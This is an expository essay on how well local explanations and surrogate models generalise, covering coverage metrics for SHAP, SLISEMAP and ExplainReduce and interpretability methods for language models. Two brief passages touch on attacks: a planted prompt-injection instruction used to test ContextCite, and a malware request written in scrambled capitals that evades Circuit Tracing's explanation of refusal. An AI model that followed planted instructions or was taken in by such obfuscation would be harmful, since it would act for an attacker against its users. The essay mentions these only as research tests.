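SHAP can reasonably be defended on the grounds that its values are shares of one prediction and were not designed to predict other points. For the pricing formula in the first section, SHAP starts from an average price of €260,000 and adds €20,000 for the area and €20,000 for the walk. As a model of switches, this explanation can produce only €260,000, €280,000 or €300,000. It can't reproduce the formula's price of €200,000 for a flat of 50 square metres that is 20 minutes from the station, even though the explanation is entirely correct.

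To use SHAP values for other points, an analyst has to turn them into coefficients. Dividing each share by the feature's distance from its average gives 2,000 per square metre and −4,000 per minute, which matches the exact formula and holds for every flat. The conversion fails for the multiplying black box at (2, 1), because $x_2$ is at its average there and its coefficient would be zero divided by zero. Björklund and colleagues write that they use the Shapley values "as the local approximation", so some of SHAP's low coverage may come from the conversion. The low scores are a good reason not to read SHAP values as a formula for other points, but they don't count against the values as an account of one prediction.

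The second defence applies to every method in the table. A local model need not cover every point, and one that did would be a global model. For example, if a toy black box returns the largest of three inputs, the local model "the prediction equals $x_1$" is exactly right for a third of the points. It also happens to be close at a few more, where another input is only slightly larger. With SLISEMAP's threshold, a perfect set of local models would have a coverage of about 0.39 on this toy data, barely above the 0.30 of a global model that is wrong about every cluster. If the data followed ten rules in equal shares, perfect local models could easily have lower coverage than the global one.

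High coverage over all points is therefore informative. Low coverage is ambiguous, so an analyst can check whether the model covers the points it is supposed to cover. For SLISEMAP, these are the neighbours on its map. Björklund and colleagues measured coverage over the nearest fifth of the points. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Data | All points | Nearest fifth on the map | Remaining four fifths |
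|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Air Quality | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Spam | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Higgs | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

So the local models are local in the intended sense. On the spam data, an average model closely predicts six in seven of its neighbours and almost no other points. Björklund and colleagues also drew maps with ten other methods, then fitted local models to them. Those models had neighbour coverages between 0.29 and 0.50 on these four tasks.

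### When the method picks the points it is tested on

Those rivals were at a disadvantage, because SLISEMAP arranges its map so that neighbours share a model, and the test uses these neighbours. Suppose the map in the four-point example places (2, 1) next to (2.5, 1), and (2, 1.5) next to (2.5, 1.5), with a wide gap between the pairs. Each one-point fit then predicts its nearest neighbour exactly, so the neighbour coverage is 1.00 even when each model's own point is left out. Yet all four models wrongly give $x_2$ no effect, and the test misses this because the map separates the points that differ in $x_2$.

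Something similar seems to have happened in Björklund and colleagues' synthetic test with three hidden rules. Without the escape heuristic, SLISEMAP grouped the points by rule hardly better than chance, but its maps still had a neighbour coverage of 0.77, compared with 0.98 with the heuristic. An analyst who saw only the 0.77 would probably have accepted a map that had mostly failed to find the rules.

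The threshold is one likely reason. A single linear model does very badly on data that follow three unrelated rules, with a mean squared error of around 9. If its errors are roughly normal, the 0.3 quantile corresponds to an error of about 1.2. The noise in the data has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a local model can be off by ten times that amount and still count as accurate. Because the threshold is tied to the global model, the test gets easier as that model gets worse. When the black box is nearly linear, the threshold becomes so strict that local models can fail with errors too small to matter.

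Supervised UMAP, which draws a map from the inputs and the target values together, gives another reason for caution. Its neighbour coverage was 0.31 on both Spam and Higgs when the targets were the black boxes' outputs, but 0.99 and 1.00 when they were the recorded classes. The latter scores are as good as SLISEMAP's 1.00 and 0.99. This is most likely because supervised UMAP puts each class in its own region, where a local model only has to return the same class every time. SLISEMAP can do this too, so its near-perfect scores on the recorded classes are weaker evidence than its 0.86 on the black boxes' outputs.

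Varying the number of neighbours, $k$, gives more information than using any one value. Björklund and colleagues chose the map's radius using coverage curves, which can be read like their error curves turned upside down. A coverage curve that starts low suggests underfitting, and one that starts high and then drops suddenly suggests overfitting.

### Points that the method has not seen

Every test so far has used the rows to which the local models were fitted. SLISEMAP's test on unseen points, described in the first section, revealed overfitting in small samples, but it also measures a local model's error on its own point, and that model had access to the answer.

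Coverage over all points avoids this problem. An analyst can leave the local models fitted to the training rows unchanged and count how many held-out points each one predicts within the threshold. The analyst doesn't have to place these points on the map, so their predictions can't influence the models. Coverage among neighbours is harder to test this way because the analyst first has to choose a new point's neighbours from its inputs alone.

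A coverage test also needs enough held-out neighbours. If a local model covers 80% of its neighbourhood, an estimate from 100 held-out neighbours has a standard error of 0.04. But if the neighbourhood holds 1% of the data, only about ten of 1,000 held-out rows will fall inside it, and the standard error rises to 0.13. Averaging over many local models makes the overall estimate more precise, but not the estimate for one person's explanation. Someone who can query the black box can generate more points nearby, but an outside auditor generally can't.

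### Covering the data with a few models

If one local model covers only part of the data, several together may cover nearly all of it. Seppäläinen and colleagues build on this idea in ExplainReduce, which they published in 2025 and have since revised. The previous section described the version that selects a small set $S$ of local models by their loss. Another version maximises the coverage of the set,

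$$C(S,\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\Big\{\,j : \min_{i\in S}\ell\big(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)\big)\le\varepsilon\Big\}\Big|,$$

which is the share of points that at least one of the chosen models predicts within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. In the toy case, the three correct rules have an average coverage of 0.39 each but cover every point between them.

The algorithm is again greedy, adding at each step the model that covers the most points not yet covered. A short argument shows where its guarantee comes from. Let $C^*$ be the coverage of the best possible set of $k$ models, and suppose the greedy set has reached $C_t$ after $t$ steps. The $k$ models of the best set together cover at least $C^* - C_t$ of the data that the greedy set has missed. At least one of them must therefore cover a $k$-th of that amount, and the greedy choice does at least as well. Each step thus closes at least a $k$-th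 of the remaining gap, so that after $k$ steps

$$C_k \ge \Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\big)^k\Big)\,C^* \ge \Big(1-\frac{1}{e}\Big)\,C^*.$$

For five models, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 67% of the best possible coverage, and for large sets the guarantee falls towards 63%. In practice the greedy sets came close to the optimum. But the guarantee is relative only to the best set that can be chosen from the same collection, so it is of little use if all the candidates are poor.

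A third version balances the two goals. It maximises

$$\lambda\, C(S,\varepsilon) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{L_0 - L(S)}{L_0},$$

where $L(S)$ is the average loss when each point uses its best model in the set, $L_0$ is the loss at the start, and $\lambda$ is usually 0.5. Seppäläinen and colleagues recommend this one. On twelve data sets, from used-car prices to telescope signals, it nearly matched the coverage of the version that maximises coverage alone, and its errors were lower. The full sets of 500 local models, which about five chosen models could usually match on test data, were themselves random samples, since generating an explanation for every row hardly helped either.

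These results are good evidence that many local explanations are redundant. They are also evidence against the models in these collections fitting only their own points, because five such models would together have low coverage and a high test error.

Coverage is harder to interpret for a set of models than for a single model, because adding a model can never lower it. The spread-out solution, with one model for every point, has perfect set coverage because each model covers its own point. Five constants, which did well on loss in the previous section, can also have high coverage. If the predictions are normally distributed and the tolerance is a quarter of their standard deviation, five evenly spaced constants cover 79% of the data, so a set of five linear models that covers 80% is barely better than constants.

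A more basic limitation is that high set coverage does not ensure low error on new data. On the Adult census income data, one global linear model covered only about 60% of the points. The full sets of local models had better coverage and lower training error, but their test error was higher. Set coverage counts a person as covered if any model in the set fits, and finding that model requires already knowing the network's prediction. For a new person, the procedure has to choose a model without that prediction and may choose the wrong one. High set coverage means that the set contains a suitable explanation, which is less useful if no one can tell which one it is.

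Seppäläinen and colleagues report that the method is insensitive to the tolerance $\varepsilon$. With six models, the test error of the balanced version hardly changed when they set $\varepsilon$ anywhere between the 10th and 50th percentiles of the black box's training losses. This is reassuring about the choice of models but not about the coverage figure, because for a fixed set of models a larger tolerance can raise coverage but never lower it.

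### Four ways to get a high coverage for nothing

A trivial local model most easily gets high coverage when predictions are unbalanced. For example, a fraud detector might give 97 of every 100 payments a fraud probability near 0.01 and the other three a probability near 0.9. A local model with all its coefficients at zero and an intercept of 0.01 would cover 97% of the payments. A correct explanation of why the detector flagged a payment may cover only the other 3%. Ranking explanations by coverage would put the useless model far above the correct one, so an analyst should report coverage separately for the rare cases.

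A loose threshold has the same effect on any data, as the last row of the four-point table shows. An analyst can plot coverage over a range of thresholds, instead of justifying a single one, and see whether the local models keep higher coverage than the alternatives across the range.

Near-duplicates are harder to spot. Suppose the data come from monthly property listings, and each flat appears ten times with almost the same details. A one-point fit for a flat then predicts all ten rows, so its coverage over ten neighbours is 1.00. The formula doesn't distinguish these rows from ten different flats. Randomly splitting the rows into training and test sets doesn't help, because most flats end up in both.

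The neighbourhood may include the point being explained. In a small neighbourhood of five points, that point contributes 0.20 to the coverage of any model that passes through it. In a neighbourhood of 81 points, a fifth of the Boston sample, it adds only about 0.01. Leaving the point out prevents it from inflating coverage and has no drawback.

Three comparisons expose most of these problems. The first compares the local model's coverage with that of a baseline, such as a constant or one global linear model, on the same data with the same threshold. For a set of five models, the fair baseline is five constants. The second comparison uses held-out points. The third is the shuffling test from the SLISEMAP study of molecules and particle jets, with coverage in place of the loss. The next table lists the gaps in each comparison.

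| Source of the inflated coverage | Does a baseline expose it? | Do held-out points? | Do shuffled predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most predictions are nearly equal | yes | no | yes |
| The threshold is loose | yes | no | yes |
| The data contain near-duplicates | no | only if all copies stay on one side of the split | no |
| The own point counts, or each model has too few points to fit | no | yes | yes |

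A constant does equally well on held-out payments and on shuffled ones, so shuffling reveals this trivial solution when testing on held-out points doesn't. Shuffling is misleading when the data contains near-duplicates. It assigns different predictions to copies of the same flat, so coverage drops, which seems to prove that the original score was real.

Shuffling is most useful for methods that determine their own neighbourhoods. The analyst must fit a new map to the shuffled predictions, since reusing the old one would leave out the step most prone to overfitting. If a map of shuffled predictions reaches a neighbour coverage of 0.80, a coverage of 0.85 on the real predictions is unimpressive.

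### A faithful copy can miss what makes the original accurate

A local model that passes all these tests reproduces the black box at many points, including new ones, but it hasn't necessarily captured why the black box predicts so well. Eshbaugh (2025) shows this in *Faithful to What?* with experiments on global linear surrogates, each fitted to a neural network's predictions over a whole data set. The experiments measure fidelity by the share of the variance in the network's predictions that the surrogate accounts for.

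On a data set of medical insurance costs, that share was 0.92. Eshbaugh then compared three models with the recorded costs. The network accounted for 0.87 of the variance in costs, an ordinary linear regression fitted directly to the costs for 0.78, and the surrogate for 0.67. The regression would therefore have been a better choice than the surrogate for someone who wanted a simple model of insurance costs.

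The linear surrogate fails to match the network because it can't contain the curves and interactions that make the network more accurate than a linear model. These may account for only a few per cent of the variance in the network's predictions, so a surrogate can miss them all and still score 0.92.

The reason the surrogate did worse than the direct regression is less clear. If both linear models minimise squared error and are scored on the rows used for fitting, the surrogate can do worse only because of errors in the network that a linear correction would remove. The shortfall is 0.11 of the variance and the network's entire error is 0.13, so a linear correction would have to remove nearly all of that error. That would be odd for a well-trained network. The size of the gap may therefore depend partly on how the data were split or how the network was trained, and it could easily be smaller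 on other data sets.

In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range, then fitted a surrogate to it. Within that range, the typical error on recorded prices was 0.72 for the surrogate and 0.52 for the network. Among the highest incomes, it was 0.84 for the surrogate and 0.93 for the network. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both cases, so it didn't show that the network had become the less accurate model among the highest incomes.

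A collection of local models can follow a network's curves more closely than one global surrogate can, so it may lose less of the network's accuracy. But coverage computed from the black box's predictions only measures how well the local models match the black box, so a local model that copies its mistakes scores higher than one that doesn't. That suits an applicant who wants to know why the black box refused a loan. An analyst who wants to learn about house prices also needs a coverage score computed from recorded prices instead of the black box's predictions.

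## Does the same problem arise in explanations of language models?

A language model reads a prompt and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An explanation of one such prediction is local in the same sense as an explanation of one flat's price, with the prompt as the point being explained. The same problem arises here, and is especially clear, because researchers can look inside the model and build a simpler copy that matches it exactly on one prompt, whether or not it matches on any others.

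An explanation of a language model can generalise within a prompt or across prompts. It generalises within a prompt if it predicts what happens when someone deletes a sentence from that prompt or alters the model's internal state while it processes the prompt. It generalises across prompts if it also holds for different text. Generalising within a prompt is useful, but it is weak evidence that the explanation will generalise across prompts.

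### An exact linear map for one prompt

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, showed that a linear system can reproduce a language model's output for a given prompt. The model represents each token $i$ as a vector $x_i$ and, after many layers, produces a vector $y$ that determines the next token. Golden computes one matrix per token such that

$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i .$$

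The construction works because each nonlinear step in these models multiplies a linear function of its input by a factor that depends on the input. The activation function Swish, for example, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its spread. Attention, the step that moves information between tokens, takes a weighted average of token vectors, with weights that depend on the tokens. Golden runs the model once on the prompt, records these factors and holds them constant. The remaining calculation is linear, and differentiating it gives the matrices.

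The match was accurate to about one part in a million. The revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reduces the error to below one part in ten trillion by storing the numbers with more digits.

This is the identity $f(x) = w(x)\cdot x$ again, with matrices in place of coefficients. In Llama 3.2 3B, each vector has 3,072 entries and each matrix has 9.4 million. An eight-token prompt therefore has 75 million matrix entries to reproduce 3,072 output numbers. Unlike the ridge solution, these entries come from the model's own weights, but they also depend on which factors the analyst freezes. For the black box $x_1x_2$ at (2, 1), freezing $x_2$ gives the coefficients (1, 0) and freezing $x_1$ gives (0, 2), the two contradictory one-point fits from the earlier example. Llama's layers contain such products, and Golden freezes one side of each. Freezing the other side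 instead, along with Swish's own multiplier, would reproduce the output equally well with different matrices.

A single Swish unit shows what exactness leaves out. Its own point here is an input of 2.

| Input | Swish | Frozen map | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (own point) | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.64 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The frozen map has a slope of 0.88, while the true slope at 2 is 1.09. Golden uses the model's ordinary derivative as a baseline and finds that multiplying it by the input doesn't come close to the output. Here too, 1.09 × 2 gives 2.18, while the output is 1.76. But a tangent generally needs an intercept, and with one, it predicts the outputs for nearby inputs better than the frozen map does. The frozen map therefore scores better on a reconstruction test without an intercept, even though its slope is wrong.

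Golden states that each map is accurate only at its own prompt, and in the revised version calls the model "pointwise linear". A short distance away, the matrices would be very different. Golden argues that real prompts consist of whole tokens, so there is no obvious need to explore the space between them. That is a fair response to concerns about tiny changes to a vector, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model would have predicted if the prompt had mentioned Oakland instead of Marin, because that prompt needs a new map.

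Golden does apply one prompt's map to other prompts, but to steer the model. It takes the map from an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplies it by the vectors of a new prompt, and mixes the result into the model's state at that layer. In one of three pilot examples, the model Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as validation that the map captures real semantic content, and it probably does capture something about bridges. However, the result suggests that the map does not generalise, because a map that held for the new prompt would have returned the state the model was already in, and mixing it in would have changed nothing.

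The matrices are more useful as a description of one calculation. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Qwen 3 14B predicts "only", and the main output directions of its matrices correspond to words such as "only", "highway" and "exit". The presence of "only" is partly automatic, since the matrices have to add up to the predicted output. Words the model didn't predict, such as "highway" and "exit", are better evidence that the matrices reflect the model's internal associations.

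### A replacement model that always matches

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a more readable copy of a language model. Language models alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's position separately. The researchers trained a substitute for the MLPs made of millions of internal features, at most a few hundred of which are active at any token. An internal feature is a unit that responds to a recognisable pattern, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 6. These features are different from the input features of earlier sections.

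They first ran this substitute in place of the MLPs without correction. On prompts that an 18-layer research model completed correctly but without high confidence, the largest substitute produced the same most likely next token as the model half the time. This tests the substitute across prompts, because the same set of features has to work for all of them.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then make the copy exact. They record the attention patterns and the divisors used in normalisation, and freeze both. At every layer and token they also add an error term, the difference between what the MLP really produced and what the substitute produced:

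$$e = y_{\text{MLP}}(p) - y_{\text{substitute}}(p).$$

The error term at each layer is constant for the prompt $p$. With these terms included, all the outputs match, as they would for any substitute for the MLPs. If every internal feature were switched off, the error terms would equal the MLPs' outputs and the match would still be perfect, which is the same as an intercept-only fit at each layer.

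Ameisen and colleagues say that the match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, and they compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point. This comparison slightly overstates how well the copy matches the model, because a constant error term corrects only the value and not the slopes. Suppose an MLP produces 5 and its substitute produces 4, so the error term is 1. If a change inside the model raises the MLP's output to 7 but the substitute's only to 4.5, the corrected substitute gives 5.5 instead of 7.

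The share of the explanation that depends on error terms is more informative. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output traced back through the copy to the prompt's tokens, and the rest started in error terms, which have no explanation. With a separate substitute for each layer, 37% traced back to the tokens. When a request to write malware was in scrambled capitals, almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so the copy couldn't show where the model's refusal came from.

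### Disturbing the model to test the copy

The copy is exact on its prompt by construction, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by switching off an internal feature in the original model and checking whether other features respond as the copy predicts. Over 20 prompts, the copy's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put all pairs of features in the same order.

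That is good evidence that the copy usually identifies which connections are strong. It is weaker evidence about their direction, because the comparison uses absolute values and so treats a feature that suppresses another the same as one that excites it. Some of the agreement also comes "for free", as the researchers put it. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost entirely from fixed weights, so an experiment is almost certain to confirm it. The real test is whether the knock-on effects appear further along. The 0.72 may include both direct and knock-on effects.

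A broader test is to disturb the copy and the original in the same way and compare the resulting changes. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because at a cosine of 0.8 even the best rescaling leaves 36% of the squared change unexplained. Over further layers the errors compounded, and the sizes of the changes became inaccurate much faster than their directions. Larger substitutes reproduced the MLPs' outputs more closely, but their responses to disturbances were, if anything, slightly less faithful, so a researcher who chose by reconstruction error alone could pick the worse explanation.

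The case studies look better than these averages. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the copy shows one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed and the approximate size did not, as the copy implies. The 8 even looks like the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits.

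They list other reasons for caution. They usually disturb a whole group of features at once, often much more strongly than switching the group off would, and they tend to report the range of layers where the effect is largest. These choices make an effect easier to find. Such experiments are suitable for checking that a path exists, but they don't show that the copy would predict the result of an arbitrary small change.

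The most serious limit concerns attention, which stays frozen in both the copy and the original during these tests. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the copy attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". This is correct, but it leaves out why the model attended to that word. The model did so because "Aunt" came before it, and this step happens in the attention pattern. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the copy similarly leaves out how the model picked the right year. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. A perturbation test with frozen attention can't reveal this omission, because it holds constant the part that is missing from the explanation.

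### Surrogates fitted to deletions

Another group of methods needs no access to the model's internal features. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, explain which sentences of a supplied text led a model to its answer. They delete random subsets of the sentences, and each time measure how probable the original answer still is. Write $v_j = 1$ if sentence $j$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The surrogate is

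$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_{j} w_j v_j ,$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of the original answer. The left-hand side, unlike a probability, can take any value, which suits a linear model better. Each weight $w_j$ estimates how much sentence $j$ supports the answer.

ContextCite uses LIME's procedure for text, except that it doesn't give more weight to deletions that leave most of the text intact. Every subset of sentences is equally likely, so about half the sentences are missing each time.

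In one example, the text has 98 sentences and the researchers use only 32 deletions to fit a surrogate with 99 unknowns, so a perfect fit would not be evidence that the surrogate is accurate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore use Lasso and measure its error on held-out deletions. With few deletions, Lasso predicted the held-out results better than ordinary least squares did, on both news summaries and question answering. Unlike a one-point fit, this fit uses 32 different results, and the penalty's assumption that only a handful of sentences matter to an answer is usually about right.

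Cohen-Wang and colleagues also compared ContextCite with attention weights, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. They tested two language models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat all the other methods at finding sentences whose removal makes the answer less probable. Its weights also ranked the effects of random deletions well.

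The most convincing test has a known answer, because the researchers hid an instruction in the text, like one an attacker might plant on a web page to take control of the model's response. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

Good predictions for random deletions can still mislead about the intact prompt. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the model gives its answer if at least one of them is present. Score the answer 1 if it appears and 0 if it doesn't. The best linear surrogate is

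$$0.25 + 0.5\,v_1 + 0.5\,v_2 ,$$

which accounts for two thirds of the variation, on new deletions as well as old ones. It implies that removing one sentence from the full text would lower the score by 0.5, when in fact nothing would happen. Random deletions hardly test this case. With 98 sentences, the chance that a random deletion leaves all but ten or fewer in place is about one in 20 quadrillion. ContextCite's other test, which removes only the one, three or five highest-ranked sentences, comes much closer to the question a user would ask.

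### When pieces of the input work together

The surrogate for the repeated fact fails because the effect of one sentence depends on the other. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, add terms for such combinations. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words singly give positive credit to "never" and to "fails", although the positive meaning belongs to the pair. The SPEX surrogate is

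$$\hat f(m) = \sum_{k\in K} (-1)^{m\cdot k}\,\hat F(k),$$

where $m$ records which pieces of the input remain. Each $k$ stands for a set of pieces, and its term changes sign according to whether an even or odd number of them remain. One term for a pair is enough to make the surrogate exact in the example of the repeated fact.

The number of possible sets doubles with every added piece, which makes it hard to test them all. SPEX assumes that only a few sets matter. It chooses which pieces to delete using an error-correcting code, a telecommunications method for recovering a message from a noisy signal, and works out the important sets from the results without trying every set. This takes far more queries than ContextCite. By Kang and colleagues' formula, an input of 1,000 pieces needs roughly 38,000 queries, which they concede may be too high a number for many uses.

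Each surrogate is tested on 10,000 random deletions and scored by the share of variation in the model's output that it accounts for. On long inputs, SPEX did up to about 20% better than methods that score each piece of the input separately. The test is strict for long inputs because a random deletion is almost certainly one the surrogate wasn't fitted to. A six-word sentence has only 64 possible deletions, so the test can't distinguish prediction from memorization.

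With so many possible terms, the score on random deletions is the main protection against overfitting. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up, gives some further reassurance, as it found that about 200 terms often matched the accuracy of a much larger set on film reviews and image captions. That is few compared with the number of test deletions, though still a lot for a person to read. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the model's behaviour depends on many combinations at once.

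SPEX also agreed with human annotators on a question about a text of 128 sentences. The most important three-sentence combination it found was exactly the three sentences they had marked as necessary. The annotators marked what a reader needs, which may not be what the model used, but a surrogate that had only fitted noise would be very unlikely to pick the same three.

### New deletions are not new prompts

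ContextCite's and SPEX's scores all measure generalisation within a single prompt. Averaging over 1,000 prompts doesn't change this, because each prompt gets its own surrogate. The average shows that the procedure works on many texts, but not that any single surrogate works on more than one. A weight for the seventeenth sentence of one article has no meaning for another article, so coverage over other prompts is undefined for these surrogates.

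An explanation of one prompt is enough for many purposes, such as checking an answer against its source by finding which sentence the model relied on. Problems arise when the explanation is used to make a claim about the model in general. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that both mentions of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer, and they suggest that it may have overfitted to the familiar puzzle.

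That is plausible, but it is a claim about how the model treats a family of puzzles, and deleting words from one puzzle can't establish it. One could test it directly by stating the prediction first, then putting the same four words into new puzzles, some with the usual danger and some without, and checking whether the model errs as predicted.

The copies in *Circuit Tracing* have an advantage here because explanations of different prompts can share the same internal features, though often they don't. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so an explanation built on the features of the first prompt would not carry over unchanged to the rest.

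Addition gave a better result, because the path Ameisen and colleagues had found for 36 + 59 was one case of a more general pattern. They examined the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt, over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed into features for a sum ending in 5. Sums are unusually easy to study this way because a researcher can list every prompt and see exactly when each feature is active. Outside such narrow domains, Ameisen and colleagues found most of these weights hard to interpret, partly because many connect features that are never active together.
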